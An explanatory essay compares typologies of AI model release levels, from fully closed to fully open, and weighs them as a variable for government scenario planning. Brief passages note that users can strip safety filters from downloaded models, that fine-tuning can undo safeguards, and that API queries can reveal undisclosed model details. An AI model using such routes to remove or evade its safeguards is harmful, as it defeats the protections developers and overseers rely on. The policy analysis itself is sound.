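# Release levels and access regimes for AI models as a variable in scenarios of the future of AI

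## What is released when an AI model is released, and what a scenario set is

Developers differ in how they make generative AI models available to the people who use them to produce text, images or computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several examples. Google did not release its Flamingo model outside the company. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own interface. Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to its Claude models, and Meta publishes its Llama models as files to download. Researchers order these options from fully closed to fully open, and each step is a release level. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six. The term "access regime" is broader and covers who may use a model, what they may do with it, on what terms, and who can withdraw it.

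Many governments and firms that plan for AI use scenario sets, which are small groups of contrasting descriptions of the future. These descriptions can differ in how available capable AI is. A typology of release levels may provide the terms for describing that difference. Whether it does depends on what a release consists of and what requirements a variable in a scenario set must meet.

### The parts of a model

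Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces good outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are expensive to produce. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The weights are useless, though, without the architecture, the code that specifies which layers the model has and how they connect. An appendix to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists what each component of a model allows people to do, and the entry for trained weights alone is "nothing". With both weights and architecture, anyone can run the model or train it further with very little computing power. In practice people also want the inference code, the program that passes an input through the model and returns the output. (Inference means using a trained model, as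 opposed to training it.) The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts architecture, weights and inference code together as "the model".

Inference code often includes safety code, such as a filter that stops users from generating pornographic images. Anyone who runs the code on their own machine can try to remove the filter. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.0 could do this easily. For later releases, the developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate content from the training data instead.

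The other parts concern how the model was made. Training code prepares the data, feeds it to the model, measures the error and updates the weights. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers. Searching for good ones is expensive, so a developer who publishes them saves others that expense. The training data may be web pages, pictures or anything else the model learned from. Documentation includes research papers, evaluation results and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. The same appendix also lists tacit knowledge, the know-how of the engineers inside a laboratory. Training an advanced model sometimes requires this knowledge, and a developer cannot simply upload it.

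Solaiman sorts all this by what people would use it for:

- **Access to the model itself** covers the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine the model.
- **Components for risk analysis** help outsiders judge what the model might do and why. They include the training data, the data for later adjustments, information about the people who rated the model's outputs, and the results of evaluations.
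- **Components for replication** help others build the same model again. They include the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements that developers collected during training.

Solaiman points out that the groups overlap. The original training data is in the group for risk analysis, but replicating a model exactly also requires it. Developers withhold training data because of privacy and consent, while competition and fear of misuse are more important reasons for withholding training code.

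A developer can release some parts of a model without the others. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the example of a model whose inference code is open while its weights stay closed, and of another whose weights are available with little documentation. This is one reason to be careful about ranking releases from less to more open.

### Querying, running, fine-tuning and inspecting

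What people can do with a model depends on which parts they hold, and on what the developer offers as a service instead.

Users can query a model, which means sending it an input and reading the output, without having any of its parts. The developer keeps everything on its own servers and provides hosted access, for example through a chat window. Software can query the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program communicates with another. API access lets a bank or a games studio build the model into its own product without having the weights.

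Running a model requires the weights, the architecture, inference code and suitable hardware. Solaiman notes that personal computers are unlikely to support large and powerful models, so people who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. They can rent machines from a cloud provider, or buy access from a company that has downloaded the weights and runs its own copy. In the second case, they query an open-weight model much as they would query a closed one.

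Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, for example to make it better at legal drafting or at a minority language. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can fine-tune their own copy. A developer can also offer fine-tuning access without handing over the weights. The customer uploads data, the developer's servers do the training, and the customer queries the adjusted model.

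Inspecting a model means looking at what happens inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access that outside safety evaluators receive into three grades. Black-box access lets them query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access adds the full set of activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input) and gradients (how much a small change in each weight would alter the result), and lets evaluators fine-tune the model. A developer can provide some of these tools through an API and keep the weights on its servers. This protection is incomplete, since evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities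 alone.

Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into that scheme. Charnock and colleagues place it in the deepest grade, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune through an API, without needing to see its activations. A developer can grant permission to change a model and permission to look inside it separately, in either order.

Access to a model is also separate from knowledge about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each of the three grades of access as including the one before, but puts "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and internal evaluation results in a separate category. Someone can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

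### Open-weight and fully open

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes. A fully open model also has public code, training data and documentation. Most open-weight models are not fully open.

Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs differences in what is released. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticises this usage and lists what a complete release would contain: training, validation and test datasets; code for data processing, training, inference and benchmark tests; supporting libraries; and detailed documentation. Meta releases its Llama models with weights and inference code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, as an example of a fully open model.

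The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI falls in between. It requires developers to release the complete training code, but if they cannot share some of the data, they can instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open.

How much the distinction matters depends on what a person wants to do. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own documents needs the weights and the code to run them, but may not need the training data. A scientist needs that data to rebuild the model from scratch, or to check whether it did well on a test because it had seen the questions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights are the critical part for regulators worried about misuse, because access to them lets people repurpose a model,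 and licence terms that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce.

### Scenario sets and critical uncertainties

Planners use scenarios when they do not trust any forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five possible versions of the world in 2030, with names such as Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Take-Off. Their main use is to test plans, and the office does not present them as predictions or assign them probabilities.

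*The Futures Toolkit*, the same office's manual, describes how to run such a test. Participants split into groups, one for each scenario. Each group assumes its scenario is true and decides whether a given policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The organisers then put the verdicts in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works only in some becomes a contingency plan or goes back for changes. Suppose a health ministry wants to build its appointment system on one foreign company's API. The plan may look fine in a scenario where many suppliers compete on price, but reckless in one where a single supplier can cut the ministry off.

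Participants decide what the scenarios should vary by listing the forces that might shape the future and placing each on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. The advice is to act now on important forces whose outcomes are fairly certain. Important forces with uncertain outcomes are called critical uncertainties, and the scenarios differ in how these turn out. *AI Scenarios 2030* has six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

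Scenario writers then give each critical uncertainty only a few values, because the number of combinations grows quickly. For its first set of AI scenarios, which it began in 2023, the Government Office for Science used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Four outcomes each would have given 4⁵ = 1,024. The analysts removed the incoherent combinations using morphological analysis, a method for checking which values can occur together. That left 13, and experts voted to choose the final five.

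The values also need names, or at least descriptions, because people in a workshop have to picture the world they are reasoning about. They can do that with "Only two companies sell access, and neither releases weights" but not with a score of 2.

The 2026 set does use scores, from 1 to 5, and describes each end of the scale. A score of 1 on distribution and model access means that a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open-weight ones, and high costs and contained releases limit public access to the most advanced systems. A score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, closed and open-weight models are similarly capable, and everyone can afford the best systems. Slow Burn scores 3 and Open Frontier scores 5.

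### Three kinds of variable

Such numbers mean different things on different kinds of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the distinctions between these kinds that statisticians still teach.

A nominal variable only distinguishes one thing from another. The numbers on football players' shirts are nominal because 9 is not more of anything than 4, so two players could swap numbers and no information would be lost.

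An ordinal variable also ranks its values. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, for example, and any labels that keep the order would work equally well. The ranking does not show how much harder one mineral is than the next.

An interval variable has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30, and the two differences remain equal after converting to Fahrenheit with a formula of the form x′ = ax + b.

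Whether an average is meaningful depends on whether the scale is ordinal or interval. If one pair of minerals is ranked 1 and 3 and another is ranked 2 and 2, both pairs average 2. On an ordinal scale, the ranks 1, 2, 3 can be relabeled 1, 2, 10 because the order stays the same. The first pair then averages 5.5 and the second still averages 2, although the minerals are the same. Stevens did not want to ban averaging ranks, which is often useful in practice, but he advised caution about conclusions drawn from the averages.

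That caution applies to the scores in *AI Scenarios 2030*. The charts that accompany the scenarios space the scores evenly, but the two descriptions do not establish that the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 5. The order of the scores is also unreliable in some cases. If two companies monopolised the frontier but sold access very cheaply, the world would match one end of the axis on ownership and the other on price.

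Release levels might give the access variable sharper values, but two issues need to be settled first. One is that a release level describes a single model, while a scenario describes a world with a great many of them. Hugging Face, the main repository for downloadable models, hosted more than 200,000 for text generation alone by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. The other issue is whether the levels are ordinal or merely nominal. Words like "gradient" and "spectrum" imply an order, in which one of any two levels is more open than the other.

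### One model, used in two ways

Even for a single model, it is hard to settle what has been released. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025 and also offers its models through a chat website. A law firm that wants help with contracts could download R1's weights or use the website.

If a law firm's lawyers use DeepSeek's chat window, they need only a browser, but their clients' contracts go to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek alone decides which version of the model they use, what it refuses to do and whether the service continues.

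If the firm downloads the weights, it has to buy or rent powerful machines and find someone to run them, but the contracts can stay in the building. The firm can fine-tune the model on its own past work, strip out its safeguards, or pass a copy to another firm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers may be unable to see any of this once a model has been downloaded. DeepSeek cannot take the weights back or repair them. If its engineers find a flaw, they can fix the hosted model for every chat user at once, but the firm's copy keeps the flaw until the firm replaces it.

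## The six release levels and how later typologies changed them

The gradient that Solaiman published in February 2023 has six release levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. DeepSeek's chat website and its downloadable weights sit at different levels. Later typologies keep most of the six but add new levels and merge or split others. The typologies disagree most about fine-tuning access. Solaiman gives it no level of its own, one later typology has no place for it, and another puts it between API access and downloadable weights.

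The levels differ in what outsiders can do with a model and in what its developer can do about it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cap how much they use it, revoke their access, patch the model's flaws and retire it.

### Solaiman's six levels

The developer has complete control over a **fully closed** model, and nobody outside can use or study it. Sometimes only one group inside the company can use it. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and if the developer announces it, they see only what the developer selects. For example, a company might publish its image generator's pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which reveal little about how the model depicts people. Solaiman's examples of fully closed models are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language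 model Gopher. Solaiman allows that the public may encounter a fully closed model inside a commercial product, which slightly blurs the boundary of this level.

In a **gradual or staged** release, the developer makes a model available in steps over a period it sets in advance. It uses the time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Solaiman's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The stages have no standard length, but Solaiman expects serious research on a model's social effects to take weeks, months or sometimes years. What outsiders can do depends on the stage. The developer can delay the next step if something goes wrong, but it cannot take back weights it has already put online. Staged release is a schedule that could lead to almost any of the other levels.

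With **hosted** access, people can do only what the developer's interface allows. Solaiman's examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Midjourney, which offers its image generator through a website and a bot on the chat service Discord. A simple interface lets people without technical training try a model, so more people can discover its flaws or misuse it. The developer keeps every power on the list above. It can require accounts, log what each user enters, block people and replace the model overnight. Outside researchers, however, cannot easily test a model systematically through a chat window.

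**Cloud-based or API** access lets a researcher run thousands of test questions automatically. Solaiman's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI first released through an API that allowed only queries. Query access alone can reveal details a developer has not published. For example, researchers used an EleutherAI testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind the API.

The developer can still track each customer and enforce limits. One common method of throttling, the token bucket, gives each user an allowance that refills at set intervals. Every request uses up part of the allowance, and a user who runs out must wait for it to refill. The developer can raise the limit for applications that it has checked and found safe. It can also install filters that return a blank response to a dangerous request, or write fixed answers to certain questions in advance.

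At the **downloadable** level, outsiders get their own copy of the model and can do what the law firm in the earlier example could do with R1. The developer still withholds something, typically the training data. Solaiman's example from a large company is Meta's language model OPT-175B. The developer loses most of its powers over the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) lists weaker monitoring and the inability to rescind access among the distinctive properties of open models.

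A **fully open** model comes with all its components. Solaiman requires only basic documentation for each one. Her examples come from organisations founded on the principle of openness. EleutherAI released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo language models along with the Pile, the dataset it built to train them. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, created the multilingual model BLOOM in over 30 working groups, which covered everything from the choice of data to the carbon footprint. Outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for the origin of a bias. The developer already gives up most of its control at the downloadable level and loses little more by releasing the remaining components.

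Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice from the release level. A developer can restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved users, or open any of them to the public. Only a fully open model cannot be gated, by definition.

### What companies released from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman based the gradient on generative AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. She placed each system at the level of its original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. Her charts cover prominent base models but not fine-tuned versions, and she does not claim that they are exhaustive. The charts also cannot include systems that companies never announced, so they probably understate how many systems were fully closed.

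She found that large companies had moved toward closed releases. Most systems were fairly open until GPT-2 in 2019, after which developers more often limited access to their language models. After 2021, the numbers of new systems and closed systems both rose sharply. Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, were the most frequent developers of closed systems, and OpenAI was the most frequent developer of systems that were restricted but not fully closed. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (weights) tended to be more open, while powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

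It is hard to tell from this pattern why the companies acted as they did. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may need more safeguards before release, but she also points to the number of large companies that could develop such models and keep them closed. Because large companies built most of the large models, the charts do not show how much of the closure came from caution about powerful models and how much from commercial interests.

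*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which found that open release was the most common approach among publicly disclosed models as of August 2023. This does not contradict Solaiman, because a count of models gives a small university model the same weight as GPT-4, while her finding was about large companies and powerful systems.

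That finding is now dated, however. OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025, for the first time since GPT-2, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the Chinese company Alibaba has become an important supplier of them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists nine major open-weight language models. Six were their developer's leading model at the time. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss were lightweight versions of stronger models, and xAI's Grok-1 was an old version. Some large companies have therefore become more open without releasing their best models. A release level does not record this difference, because it describes one model and not the company's others.

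### Brammer's seven levels

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, revised the gradient for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. She drew on a working group, a survey and interviews with people from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Her aim was to rate how several kinds of risk change as access increases, so she separated levels where she expected the risks to differ. They run from 0 to 6:

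- **Level 0, fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer, or outside one part of it, has access to any component.
- **Level 1, paper publication.** The developer publishes a technical paper about the model.
- **Level 2, query API access.** The model stays on the developer's servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs, but learn nothing directly about how the model arrived at them.
- **Level 3, modular API access.** The model stays on the developer's servers, but users also get some information about its training or access to some of its components. They cannot modify or fine-tune it.
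- **Level 4, gated downloadable access.** People can download the model and some components after they apply or register.
- **Level 5, non-gated downloadable access.** Anyone can download them, without registration, payment or terms of use.
- **Level 6, fully open access.** Anyone can download every component.

Paper publication is the oddest of these, since a paper doesn't let anyone use the model. Brammer includes it because papers help other people build similar models. A paper can prove that a capability is possible, describe the training process and give the settings that worked best. This most helps readers in what she calls a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A developer cannot withdraw that knowledge once it is public.

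Still, a paper fits awkwardly on a scale of access. Solaiman counts papers among the components that help with replication, so a fully closed model can have a detailed paper. Brammer gives Gopher and Imagen as examples of Level 0, but their developers had published research papers about both, so by her definitions they belong at Level 1. She also says that the debate over how much to reveal in papers, once among the most contentious in the field, had been replaced by one over releasing the models themselves.

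Brammer divides API access by what users can learn about the model. A person typing into a website and a program sending requests both receive only outputs at Level 2, so the level includes most of what Solaiman calls hosted access as well as ordinary API access. Combining them is reasonable in a study of what outsiders can find out about a model, but it omits a distinction that is important in a study of markets, because companies can build products on an API and can hardly do so on a chat window.

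Level 3 is meant for research. Suppose a university team wants to know why a model gives biased answers about job applicants. At Level 2 the team can only compare answers, but at Level 3 the developer might also describe the training data or open up a component of the model, which would help the team interpret those answers. The developer can log everything the team does and end its access at any time, but there is still some risk that researchers will learn enough to reverse-engineer the model.

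This scheme has no level for staged release. Brammer discusses it under modular API access, as a way of opening up more of a model over time, and uses GPT-2 as the example. GPT-2 fits poorly there because OpenAI published its weights for download. She acknowledges that her gradient leaves out the timing of releases.

A typology that separates gated from non-gated downloads adds information about who receives the files. The developer of a gated model such as OPT-175B has some idea of who has a copy and can make applicants accept terms of use. Brammer nevertheless considers the risks of gated and non-gated downloads only marginally different, because a gated model can leak once someone has downloaded it.

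### Degrees of openness among downloadable models

Brammer does not specify exactly what people can download at her downloadable levels. Her definition allows a developer to withhold the training data and even the weights, without which nobody can use the model right away. She gives the language model Mistral 7B as an example of full openness, although the French company Mistral released the weights under a permissive licence but did not release the training data.

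*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* observes that people who call a model "open-source" may mean either of Solaiman's last two levels, fully open or downloadable without gating. The downloadable level needs further division because its risks and benefits depend on which combination of components the developer publishes.

If a developer publishes training and inference code but no weights, outsiders can run the model only after training it themselves. Meta initially released its LLaMA model this way, giving the weights only to approved researchers. Few organisations could afford that training in 2023, because the computing for a leading model cost $10 million to $100 million.

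If a developer releases a model's weights and architecture, others don't have to repeat the expensive training, and they can write any missing inference code themselves or have a chatbot write it. If the developer also publishes the code that cleaned and loaded the data, others can reproduce the model with less effort.

A release of code without weights also becomes more useful to outsiders as training gets cheaper, even though the model stays at the same release level. Training GPT-3, the most powerful language model of June 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. By September 2022, better chips and more efficient algorithms had made it theoretically possible to train an equally powerful model for $450,000.

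*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* calls for a larger project, with open-source developers at its centre, to establish what people can do with each of these combinations. It does not arrange the combinations on a numbered scale. It also leaves out licences, on the grounds that someone planning serious harm will ignore them.

Bommasani and colleagues take the opposite view of licences and use them to divide the open end of their gradient, which they adapted from Solaiman's. Models released with weights, data and code are at one level if their use is restricted and at a higher level if it is not. They put BLOOM at the lower of these levels because its licence forbids certain uses, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX at the top. Solaiman and Brammer both call BLOOM fully open. Nobody disputes which files BigScience released, only whether a legal restriction makes a model less open when nothing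 technical prevents people from ignoring it. The restriction clearly makes the model less open to a hospital that obeys the law but makes little difference to a criminal.

### Where fine-tuning belongs

The same gradient places fine-tuning through an API at its own level, above ordinary API access and below downloadable weights. Its 2023 example was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The *International AI Safety Report* kept this arrangement in its January 2025 edition, with GPT-4o as the example, and in its 2026 edition. The 2025 edition also compares each level with ordinary software, likening hosted access to Google Docs, fine-tuning access to business software that customers can adapt with the vendor's tools, and open weights to Microsoft Word on one's own computer.

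In Solaiman's gradient, fine-tuning is an optional function that a developer can add to an API, so her API level covers a fairly wide range of access. She recommends API access for research partly because researchers are unlikely to create a "modified version" of the model, but a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API does create one.

Brammer's gradient has no level for fine-tuning a model on the developer's servers, although OpenAI already offered this service when she wrote. Query access covers only outputs, modular access (Level 3) comes with controls that prevent fine-tuning, and at Level 4 users download the model. A company that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's servers could do more than Level 3 allows, but it never received the files that define Level 4.

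The reason for a separate level is the control a developer keeps when customers train a model on its servers. Suppose an insurer uploads several hundred old letters to OpenAI's servers to train a model that writes in its house style. OpenAI can inspect the letters before training begins, refuse the job, test the result, log the queries and shut the adjusted model down. The developer of an open-weight model could do none of this if the insurer downloaded the model and trained it in its own offices.

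The insurer's model is also no longer the one that OpenAI tested before release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* contrasts controlled access with the release of open weights. Under controlled access, every user queries the one model that the developer evaluated, and the developer keeps its powers over it. When a developer releases open weights, people turn the model into many versions, the original evaluation does not carry over to them, and the developer receives no information about them. Fine-tuning access falls between the two, because it also produces many versions to which the original evaluation may not apply, but they all remain on the developer's servers.

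This matters for safety because fine-tuning can undo a developer's precautions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that it can restore dangerous capabilities that the developer had removed, and notes that the owner of an API can inspect the training data for signs of this. But Özcan and colleagues describe evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards through small changes that seem harmless, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. In such cases the data may contain nothing suspicious, so the developer would have to test the adjusted model, and its tests might also miss the damage. The developer could still shut the model down once someone noticed the problem.

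Release levels are supposed to describe what users can do as well as how much control the developer keeps, so an API with fine-tuning needs a separate level from one without it. A user who can change a model's behaviour can do much more than one who can only query it. Fine-tuning access is the clearest case in which users gain a great deal while the developer gives up little control. A gradient that leaves it out makes downloadable weights look like the only way to adapt a model.

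### How the levels correspond

The table below matches the levels of the three full gradients. The column for Bommasani and colleagues also applies to both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which use the same seven levels under slightly different names. The distinctions by component in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* would subdivide the row for public downloads.

| What outsiders receive | Solaiman | Brammer | Bommasani and colleagues |
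|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fully closed | Level 0, fully closed | Fully closed |
| A technical paper | No counterpart | Level 1, paper publication | No counterpart |
| Access that grows in planned steps | Gradual or staged | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Use through a website or app | Hosted | Level 2, query API | Hosted access |
| Queries from their own software | Cloud-based or API | Level 2, query API | API access to model |
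| Queries plus some components or training information | No counterpart | Level 3, modular API | No counterpart |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | No separate level (optional part of API) | No counterpart | API access to fine-tuning |
| A download for approved users | No separate level (downloadable, gated) | Level 4, gated downloadable | No counterpart |
| A download for anyone | Downloadable | Level 5, non-gated downloadable | Weights available |
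| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | No separate level (BLOOM is fully open) | No separate level (BLOOM is Level 6) | Weights, data and code available with use restrictions |
| Weights, data and code, without restrictions on use | Fully open | Level 6, fully open | Weights, data and code available without use restrictions |

Brammer's scheme and the one by Bommasani and colleagues both have seven levels and appeared in the same month, but their level numbers do not correspond. Counting from the closed end, Brammer's fourth level is modular API access, which rules out fine-tuning, while the fourth level in the other scheme is fine-tuning access. Anyone who compares results from two studies therefore needs the definitions as well as the level numbers.

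Even the broad labels vary. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described public access to GPT-4o through ChatGPT as partially open. The 2026 edition notes that people often call the first four levels, which include access through a website, "closed".

### Gradients, scores and binaries

A gradient is only one way to describe openness. In February 2024 Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the Columbia Convening on Openness in AI. In the proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) sorts earlier work into gradients, scores and binaries.

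The gradients include Solaiman's and the version by Bommasani and colleagues. Some work in this group does not place models on a single line. A set of radar charts shows the openness of a model's code, data and weights separately, and a scheme from the Digital Public Goods Alliance also gives each component its own degree of openness.

A score combines many separate judgments about a model. *Opening up ChatGPT*, a project at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assesses language models on 13 criteria, such as whether the training data is available and whether there is a peer-reviewed paper. On many of them, a model can be rated open, partly open or closed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators and also covers the labour that went into a model and the policies on its use.

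A score can separate two models that share a release level, for instance when one is much better documented. But a total can also hide what matters most to a particular user. If every criterion counts equally, a model with open weights and secret data can tie with a model that has open data and secret weights, even though a user can run only the first on their own laptop. EleutherAI objected to the transparency index for a different reason, arguing that scores encourage people to treat transparency as a goal in itself rather than as a way to serve other values such as accountability.

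Binary typologies classify models as open or not open. The Open Source Initiative's definition, still a draft at the time, is the obvious example. Binary typologies suit a law that specifies who gets an exemption, or a company that wants to know whether it may call its model open source.

Basdevant and colleagues also classify *The Model Openness Framework* as a binary, even though it has three classes. Class III contains the minimum that people need to use a model, Class II adds tools, and Class I requires every component under an open licence. Each class works like a binary, because a model either has all the required components under suitable licences or does not qualify. The framework can therefore be a binary for a developer seeking a certificate, but the three classes together form a short gradient that a researcher can use to compare models.

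The convening itself proposed a map of components. It covers datasets, code and weights, the hardware and software beneath the model, and the product built on top, along with the documentation, safeguards and licence of each part. This describes an open model more fully than any of the gradients does. However, the map concentrates on systems whose weights people can at least download, so it is little help in comparing a chat website, an API and a fine-tuning service. The gradients offer more detail for scenarios about hosted models.

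## Whether the levels form a true order

The idea that releases form a single order is still current. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a review, presents a spectrum from fully closed to fully open as a central insight of recent work. It also cites a study by Paris and colleagues that identified 98 distinct concepts of openness, which are unlikely to all rank releases in the same order.

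There are two ways to test the order. The levels pass the cumulative test if each one grants everything the previous level grants, plus something more. They pass the outcome test if some consequence of release, such as the risk of misuse, steadily rises or falls from one level to the next. A pass on the outcome test applies only to the consequence tested, so levels that are in order of misuse risk may not be in order of bias or cost.

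### What each level grants

Staged release fails the cumulative test because it is a schedule and doesn't grant a fixed amount of access. OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the weights of the smallest version. Stability AI, as Solaiman describes, began its staged release of Stable Diffusion with a hosted model and released the weights later. Both count as staged release, but people with the small GPT-2 could do far more with their copy than people who used Stable Diffusion through a website. The GPT-2 users could also do more than is possible at the next level up, which is hosted access.

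Brammer's gradient has no staged level, but it has a similar problem with papers. The step from paper publication (Level 1) to query access (Level 2) lets people use the model but takes away the knowledge of it that a paper gives readers. *Structured access* (2022) describes query access as separating software as a tool from software as information, so that customers get the tool without what they would need to recreate it. Many developers publish a paper and also open an API, but Brammer's definition of query access doesn't require the paper.

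Users can also have less information about a model at Level 4 than at Level 3. A research team with modular API access at Level 3 may receive information about the training data, while a team that downloads a model at Level 4 may get the weights without it. The Level 4 team can change the model but is less able to explain where a bias came from.

The levels at the open end of the gradient come closer to a true order. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists degrees of openness that mostly nest. Models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition offer more than open-weight models, and fully open models offer more still. Licences can still upset this order. BLOOM ranks above Mistral 7B under the definitions of Bommasani and colleagues because its release is more complete, even though its licence forbids some uses that Mistral's allows.

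Charnock and colleagues design levels for outside safety evaluators that pass the cumulative test by raising access and information together. Their lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, the middle one grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels work as a standard for what developers should give evaluators, but they would not cover everything developers actually release, because they have no place for a model with public weights and almost no documentation.

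Even where each release level includes all the permissions of the level below, a higher level may not enable people to do more. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) separate the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for. They imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority dialect. The licence lets anyone modify the model, but the dialect's speakers may not know that "open source" means they can do so, or may be unable to afford the computing power. Downloadable weights give users more permissions than a fine-tuning service does, but an affordable fine-tuning service would be more useful to a community that can neither buy nor rent the hardware.

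### What happens to six risks along the levels

Brammer supplies material for the outcome test. She rated six risks at each of her seven levels, using five grades from low to high:

- **Malicious use** covers fraud, disinformation, attacks on infrastructure and similar abuses.
- **Compliance failure** means that developers or users ignore the rules and safeguards for a model.
- **Loss of human oversight**, which Brammer calls "taking the human out of the loop", means that a model acts on its own decisions without a person checking them.
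- **A race to the bottom** happens when developers cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors.
- **Capability overhang** refers to abilities in a model that its developer did not foresee.
- **Reinforcing bias** means that a model entrenches existing prejudice or inequality.

The ratings in this table come from her level-by-level explanations.

| Risk | 0: Fully closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
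|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium or medium-high | High |
| Loss of human oversight | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
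| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Brammer rates the risk of compliance failure at Level 5 first as medium and then as medium-high. With either rating, this risk never decreases from one level to the next. The risks of malicious use and loss of human oversight never decrease either, so all three pass the outcome test.

Three risks fluctuate in Brammer's ratings, though she concludes that only the risk of reinforcing bias does. The risk of a race to the bottom rises to medium when a developer publishes a paper, because competitors may learn from it where they can cut corners. It returns to low at query access, which reveals much less. Capability overhang also dips after paper publication. Brammer reasons that a developer cannot control what people do with published information but can watch how they use an API and cut them off. This dip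 is only one grade, so it deserves little weight.

Leaving paper publication off the gradient removes both dips. The race to the bottom then runs low, low, medium, medium-high, high, high, and capability overhang never falls. Paper publication, the level that most clearly fails the cumulative test, therefore also causes two of the three failures on the outcome test.

Even without the paper level, bias rises from medium-high at fully closed to high at query access, and then falls to medium. Brammer's explanation is that bias depends on both how many people a model reaches and how closely outsiders can examine it. A chat service may have millions of users who can't see the training data. Downloadable models are easier to examine and, in her account, have far fewer users because they need powerful hardware. But the number of users depends on who runs the model. A company can download an open-weight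 model and offer it to millions of people through its own website, and most of them will know no more about it than ChatGPT's users know about ChatGPT.

Five of the six risks rise steadily from query access upward, while bias steadily falls. If Brammer's ratings are right, a planner who cares only about models that outsiders can use could therefore treat Levels 2 to 6 as ordered for these risks.

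The ratings are judgments. Brammer drew on existing research where she could and relied on her working group where the research had gaps. She knew of no study that had identified a loss of human oversight, so those ratings are the group's best estimate. The ratings for a race to the bottom are based on the assumption that the winner takes the whole market. Brammer also treats unknowns as amplifying risk, and developers know least about how people use downloaded models, so some of the rise in the ratings toward the open end may reflect that ignorance.

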